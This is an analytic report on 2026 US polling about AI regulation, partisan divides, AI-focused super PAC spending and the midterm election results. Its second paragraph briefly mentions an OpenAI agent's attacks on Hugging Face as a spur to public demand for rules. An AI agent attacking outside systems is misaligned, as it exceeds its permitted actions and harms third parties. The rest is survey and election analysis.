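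In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation repeated questions that had drawn majorities in both parties, this time in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. It surveyed almost 40,000 people there between May 27 and August 17, after national surveys in February and March. On each of 14 topics, including AI, most of the proposals won majorities of both parties in every place surveyed, according to the program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Because the program chose proposals that were already popular, the results don't show how much the parties agree overall, but they are a fair test of whether earlier agreement lasted, and on AI most of it did. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes what is probably the same project, in which battleground voters strongly favored a new federal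 AI agency and a government safety test.

After the OpenAI agent's attacks on Hugging Face, several pollsters found strong demand for AI rules. Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI in September, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In October, 74 percent supported a bipartisan regulatory agency in a Harvard and Harris poll, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent thought so in an AP-NORC Center poll, almost the same as the 63 percent who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. These pollsters asked different questions, so the results do not form a trend, but they make it unlikely that demand for oversight had collapsed by the election.

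### Trust in the regulator

The parties' views have changed much more on whether the US government can regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) uses surveys from 2024 and February 2026 to give the shares of people with little or no confidence that it can.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
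|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Distrust of the government fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 20 among Democrats, probably because Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in 2026, so sampling error does not explain changes this large.

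Overall distrust of companies stayed at 59 percent while the parties went from nearly identical views to a 12-point gap. A poll series that does not report results by party could hide a split like this, and Fox News' question about confidence in federal regulation may be an example. Confidence went from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in January 2026, a drop within sampling error for samples of about 1,000, Fox's usual size. Fox News called the view largely consistent, though RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the drop as a growing belief that the government cannot do the job.

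People can distrust the government and still want rules on AI. In February, 74 percent of Democrats doubted that the federal government could regulate AI well, and about the same share said in an Annenberg survey that it had regulated too little. But the shift in trust may affect which kind of law each party accepts. Republicans who trust Trump's government have more reason to be content with light federal rules, while Democrats have more reason to want states and courts as a backup.

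### How wide the party gap is

The gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the question. In a May 2026 poll, 77 percent of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, 2026). The party breakdown Fox published is for a different question, in which large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

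In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68 percent of respondents overall favored a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies can release them widely, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The institute also found broad agreement that the industry needs guardrails, as Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports. In another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered a question in September about whether they put safety or innovation first. The one page of results doesn't include a sponsor's name.

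The Center Square (2026), a news service, asked 2,585 registered voters in early June whether there was too little government regulation of AI, a question similar to Annenberg's.

| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, Aug. 2025 | Government test before use | 84 | 81 | −3 | University |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 (Tech.co) | The industry needs guardrails | 77 | 82 | 5 | Advocacy group |
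| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 77 | 83 | 6 | News organization |
| *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | Safety before innovation | 73 | 80 | 7 | Not named |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (Star-Telegram) | Government review before release | 64 | 76 | 12 | Advocacy group |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | Too little regulation | 37 | 53 | 16 | News organization |
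| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Too little regulation | 58 | 80 | 22 | University |

The parties are closest when a poll question states a priority or describes a particular rule, and furthest apart when people are asked to judge how much the government has done. Their answers to that are partly a judgment of Trump's administration, which would widen the gap. The word "regulation" may also put off some Republicans who would accept a safety test. Either way, a lawmaker could find more Republican support by proposing a specific safeguard than by calling for more regulation.

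The polls that advocates paid for don't differ much from the others here. The gap in Fox News' poll is about the same as the gap in the AI Policy Institute's poll on guardrails. The exact level of support is more doubtful. The institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 81 percent of voters in competitive Senate states preferred guardrails and 6 percent favored no regulation, but someone who wants only light rules could easily choose guardrails.

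It is unclear whether most Republicans want more AI regulation than they have. In Annenberg's poll, 58 percent of Republicans said there was too little, compared with 37 percent in The Center Square's. Part of the difference comes from people without an opinion, who were 18 percent of The Center Square's full sample and 1 percent of Annenberg's. But the polls still differ widely among all respondents with an opinion, with about 55 percent of The Center Square's voters and 69 percent of Annenberg's adults saying "too little." Few people thought there was too much regulation, only 13 percent in The Center Square's poll and 8 percent in Annenberg's.

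### MAGA and other Trump voters

In May 2026, Politico compared Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement with those who do not. Across both groups, only 13 percent wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out.

| View | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Put safety and regulation first, even if China develops AI faster | 42 | 54 |
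| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42 | 51 |
| The administration has done enough to ensure the US leads on AI | 55 | 43 |

Another 42 percent of MAGA voters chose to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. This tie should not count as a rejection of oversight, because the question made voters choose between safety and speed. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. He also thought Americans wanted moderate outcomes and did not want "to shut the whole thing down."

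The MAGA tie also contrasts with a Fox News poll from the previous December, in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Fox polled all voters and, unlike Politico, did not tell them that caution might let China move ahead.

When pollsters mention that regulation could make the United States fall behind in AI, support usually survives but weakens. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. In a March poll by Napolitan News Service (2026), 43 percent considered limited regulation the bigger risk, 33 percent chose strict rules that might help China, and 23 percent were unsure. In another Politico poll in September,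 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were divided over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead.

In a CNBC poll in October, about 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The question was about pausing development, and the option most of them chose still included federal rules. Politico asked a different question in May, so the two results cannot show whether MAGA supporters have moved toward faster development.

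Among the same MAGA supporters, 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their homes, while 40 percent would oppose one. Supporters of light regulation can win over many of these voters with an argument about China, but that argument works less well against drawbacks the voters can see.

### Does ideology explain support for regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that support for AI rules did not split along ideological lines, even though conservatives in many countries prefer lighter regulation of business. In a study published in July, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far respondents agreed that "AI requires regulation," on a scale from 1 to 7, and Americans were among the most supportive.

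The two political scientists measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibility for people. They averaged each person's answers and sorted people into left, center and right. After they controlled for age, education, income and views of AI, neither ideology nor trust in government had a significant effect on support for regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it.

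They then ran an experiment in which each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Aiming for safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, raising the chance that someone chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. Americans preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favor government rules more strongly than people on the right, but they did not find that difference.

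The study is evidence against the idea that support for AI rules is just an expression of left-wing economic views, but it is weaker evidence about Republicans and Democrats. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and the main result on ideology pools all seven countries, so averaging could hide a gap in one of them. Economic views are also different from party loyalty, since an American can favor government help for the poor and still vote for Trump.

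A German study suggests that the distinction matters. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people and classified them by how they intended to vote. They concluded that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought European rules were adequate. The two studies also differ in year, country and method, so how they measured politics may not fully explain their different results. Together they suggest that partisan loyalty could divide people over AI even where economic beliefs do not.

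American polling offers some evidence that conservatives see AI as an exception to their usual view of regulation. In a November 2025 Demand Progress poll, 61 percent of Republicans worried more about too much government regulation of business in general, and 25 percent worried more about too little. On AI, 62 percent worried more about too little regulation and 24 percent about too much. Demand Progress opposes preemption, but its position is unlikely to explain why the answers to two similar questions in one survey differed so much.

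### Would Trump change Republican minds?

If ideology does not hold Republicans to a position on AI, party leaders can more easily change their views. Trump has strong influence over Republicans in general. In a May 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, 71 percent of Republicans, and 87 percent of those favorable to the MAGA movement, said they would vote for a primary candidate he endorsed over a Republican incumbent he opposed.

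A proper test of Trump's influence on opinion about AI would describe the same proposal to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one that he supports it. None of the polls here did that. Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment came closest, but it did not vary Trump's endorsement.

The advocacy group ARI paid Morning Consult to ask 750 Republican voters in May 2026 about positions held by Trump and his officials. When voters were told that Trump was considering federal testing of advanced AI before release, 77 percent supported the idea. When they were told he had called for some safeguards on advanced AI, 89 percent agreed. Support was similar on questions that did not mention him, with 85 percent supporting independent audits and 81 percent willing to let the government delay a dangerous system. Mentioning Trump seems to have added little support, but the questions covered different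 policies, and there was no comparison group.

ARI also asked Republicans to choose between statements by two of Trump's advisers. They preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "we're going to make sure that things stay safe" to David Sacks's "we've got to let the private sector cook" by 71 to 12 percent. Bessent's line is hard to disagree with, so the margin is weak evidence of which policy Republicans prefer. The poll does suggest one reason their support for oversight has lasted. Trump has opposed state laws and strict rules but endorsed some safeguards, so Republicans who want oversight don't have to feel disloyal.

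Republicans have mixed impressions of Trump's position on AI. In the September poll without a named sponsor, 42 percent thought he put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first, and 30 percent were unsure. Though 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent had no opinion. A clearer message from Trump could most easily move those undecided Republicans, in either direction.

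Republicans and Democrats have begun to feel differently about AI itself. In May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, according to Axios (2026), which suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring his party. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). These figures fit Axios' explanation, but Democrats may instead be reacting against companies that have grown close to Trump, and neither poll can distinguish between the two explanations.

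Republicans' warmer feelings toward AI have not yet reduced their demand for rules. In April, Fox News found that 53 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of MAGA Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavorably. Yet Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who wanted the government to do more did not decline that spring and summer. Voters' general opinion of AI also swings more than their demand for regulation does. Napolitan News Service found that the share of voters calling AI programs good for America exceeded the share calling them bad by 1 point in 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025. The two shares were equal in March 2026.

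Agreement between the parties on AI oversight would be at greater risk if oversight became known as a Democratic cause. In April, Fox News found voters closely divided on which party would handle AI better. By late September, Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic lead. The two pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so the lead may not be new. But if Democrats campaign on AI safety and Trump attacks their proposals by name, Republicans will have a clearer signal to oppose oversight than he had given them by the autumn of 2026.

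## Did AI oversight decide votes in the 2026 elections?

AI oversight probably did not decide most races for Congress. Very few voters named AI as their most important issue on November 3, 2026, and a candidate's party predicted the result far better than the candidate's position on AI. But Democrats won both houses, so the election changed who will write any federal AI law. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, though those votes were mostly about electricity, water and land.

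### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, wanted one federal law to replace state AI laws. It set out to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, as Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage. It ran one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans so that it would have allies whichever party won.

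Public First copied that design, supporting candidates in both parties, but had the opposite goal of binding rules on frontier developers. Its donors included researchers at Anthropic, a frontier developer, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, so the contest over AI regulation was partly between AI companies. Anthropic's own gifts went to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend them on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

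Two more groups favored regulation but concentrated on defeating candidates. Unions of teachers and professors, along with employees of AI companies, funded Guardrails Alliance, which said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic." Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helped lead the other group, Tomorrow Together.

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections, with $27.9 million coming from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups favoring regulation. The final totals may be somewhat higher because the committees still had to file reports with the Federal Election Commission by December 3. Leading the Future spent less than its opponents and finished with more than $20 million, and it says it is preparing for 2028.

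### A primary in Manhattan

Most of the money went into primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. He had sponsored the state's RAISE Act in the Assembly, so he was an obvious person for the industry to make an example of and for the other side to protect.

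Millions of dollars went to both sides of this one primary, so the result cannot show how much either network's advertising influenced voters. It is even weaker evidence of what the rest of the country thinks of preemption.

The networks then pulled back. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. The super PACs may also have judged that a few million dollars would matter more in safe-district primaries, which usually decide who gets the seat, than in contested November races, where the parties' own spending can far exceed it.

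### Results on November 3

Gage names the candidates whom each group supported or opposed in the general election, apart from Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida 25th) | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina 1st) |
| Alliance for a Better Future (supported) | None | Susan Collins (R, Maine Senate), Mike Rogers (R, Michigan Senate), Ashley Hinson (R, Iowa Senate) |
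| Public First (supported) | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (D, California 11th), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (R, Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (R, Texas 9th) |
| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Jon Husted (R, Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (R, Kansas Senate), and Republican representatives Juan Ciscomani (Arizona), Tom Barrett (Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin) and Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania) |
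| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (R, Arizona 1st), Jimmy Gomez (D, California 34th) |

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other general-election contest. Federal records show that the network spent $3.2 million to support Senator Graham, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, the physician Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), portrayed her as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living.

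Graham's defeat is the best single piece of evidence that AI moved votes, because Andrews built so much of her campaign on the issue. But as Franzen notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), Democrats also won Senate races that night in Texas and in Kansas, where they had not won one since 1932. South Carolina may have flipped for the same reasons.

### Why a win rate is weak evidence

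The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed that about 92 percent of its candidates won in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, sorted Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

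A group that opposes candidates can get the same effect by choosing people who are likely to lose. Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that count includes Husted twice because he was on both lists. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate.

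The swing was visible a month before the vote. Democratic candidates for the House led by 8 points among registered voters, and 44 percent of voters said they saw their vote as one against Trump, according to Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*. Only 30 percent of Americans approved of his performance.

Party explains nearly all the results in the table. AI groups supported 16 of the candidates. All five Democrats among them won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate supported them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but four of the five Republicans it supported also lost. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing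 candidates, and the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by Public First.

Gomez, a Democrat, lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. A swing toward Democrats cannot explain that loss, though one race proves little. Collins lost even though she had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025. Maine voters evidently did not consider that reason enough to keep a Republican senator.

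### Advertisements about preemption

Only one documented campaign asked voters to punish members of Congress for trying to block state AI laws. In the last week of October, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in ads attacking Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett for voting for the 2025 budget bill while it contained the moratorium. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that a poll the group commissioned in their districts found voters more worried about efforts to block state regulation than about data centers.

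All four of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, but the ads were probably not the reason. They began less than a week before Election Day, when many people had already voted. Nearly every House Republican had voted for the same bill, and several who were not targeted also lost, including Zach Nunn and Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey. Still, the campaign shows that Democratic strategists thought an obscure clause in a tax bill could hurt its supporters 17 months later. Republicans considering a vote for another bare moratorium will have to expect similar ads.

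### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

Almost no voters chose AI when pollsters asked them to name the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Roughly three in ten chose health care, immigration, the Iran war, AI or another issue. The survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so it is the best guide to which issues mattered most to voters overall.

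Two smaller polls measured AI directly. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) found that 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in battleground House districts said in May that AI should be Congress's top priority. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI had driven 1 percent of votes, putting it last on the list. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the result at an event that Mills describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

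Exit polls seem to contradict this. In NBC's, 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage reports. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on a similar majority. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. All three reports probably draw on the same polling, because the television networks have long shared their exit polls.

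The polls asked different questions, which explains most of the gap. Voters who rate each issue separately can call six of them major factors, but they will usually pick the cost of living if they must choose one. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, so the 56 percent includes people who were angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on AI law.

An issue can matter to voters without changing how they vote. CBS found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters may also have been unsure which party to reward. In July, 51 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

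Cygnal asked in its poll which industries Democrats should crack down on after their victory, and respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This fits the broad support for regulation in earlier polls. Voters seem to have wanted the government to act on AI, but few of them chose a candidate for that reason.

### The data-center measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio. They approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The only vote that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican places voted.

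Votes against data centers are the clearest evidence from the election that people in both parties will vote against the AI industry when they can, but they are much weaker evidence of what those people think about AI law. Candidates who criticized data centers online complained about electricity costs, land, water and the lack of jobs, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. A town could have the same objections to an aluminum smelter. Banning a data center would not change what a chatbot may say to a child or whether a frontier developer must publish a safety plan, and the company can build somewhere else.

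The data center measures also did not put voters at odds with preemption as Trump proposed it, because he had exempted data centers. A person could vote to keep a data center out of town and still favor a single national rule for AI models. The measures came from places where residents already had a reason to organize, so the country as a whole might have voted less one-sidedly.

Even so, people connect the two subjects. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless," and some apparently wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI shaped how people saw data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about feeling that they were losing control of their world. He also warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, because some places want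 the investment.

### Was it an AI election?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in Transformer the morning after the vote, Shakeel Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But Hashim, who had argued in 2025 against a broad preemption deal, thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

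Others gave AI more credit. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) says anger over data centers helped fuel the Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer pointed to Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers (essay summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). According to Mamo, Abbott had also grown more skeptical of data centers before the vote, so the candidates may have been closer on the issue by November than Hinojosa's promise suggests.

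Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from skeptic to booster, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters. This does not by itself show that AI policy decided their races, because Newsweek does not say how many of the surviving House Republicans were also boosters. If most were, boosters would make up most of the losers in any year that went badly for the party. The parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and clearly different only on data centers.

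Hashim's reading fits the evidence better. The national swing was large enough to account for nearly all the documented results, and AI ranked last when voters had to choose. Data centers probably did help Democrats by giving them a local example of rising costs and of Republicans' closeness to large companies. That could have decided very close races, but the polls cannot show which ones.

### What the new Congress changes for preemption

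Republican leaders will lose control of the floor in both houses on January 3, 2027, so they will no longer be able to put a moratorium into a budget or defense bill, as they tried to do in 2025. Senator Cantwell, who led the Senate fight against the moratorium, is next in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, will be a member of the House.

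Preemption can still return as part of a bill that regulates AI companies. Hashim predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He also expected lawmakers to fear the industry's super PACs less after the PACs' losses.

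Revell points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that Trump's veto is the obstacle to a strong AI bill. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both houses, so even with 56 senators Democrats would need 11 Republicans. Hashim thought Trump might sign a strong bill after such a midterm defeat, but admitted that nothing about Trump was certain. Trump can therefore still bargain with his signature, and he is likely to ask for preemption of state AI laws in return.

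He has less leverage than before, though, because a stalemate leaves state laws in force. Companies that want uniform rules need Congress to act, and they will have to win over the party that most of their losing candidates ran against. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could still produce a federal standard.

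Newton was more cautious, because Congress had mostly left judges and juries to regulate social media after 2016. If Congress does the same with AI, the states and the courts will keep writing the rules.
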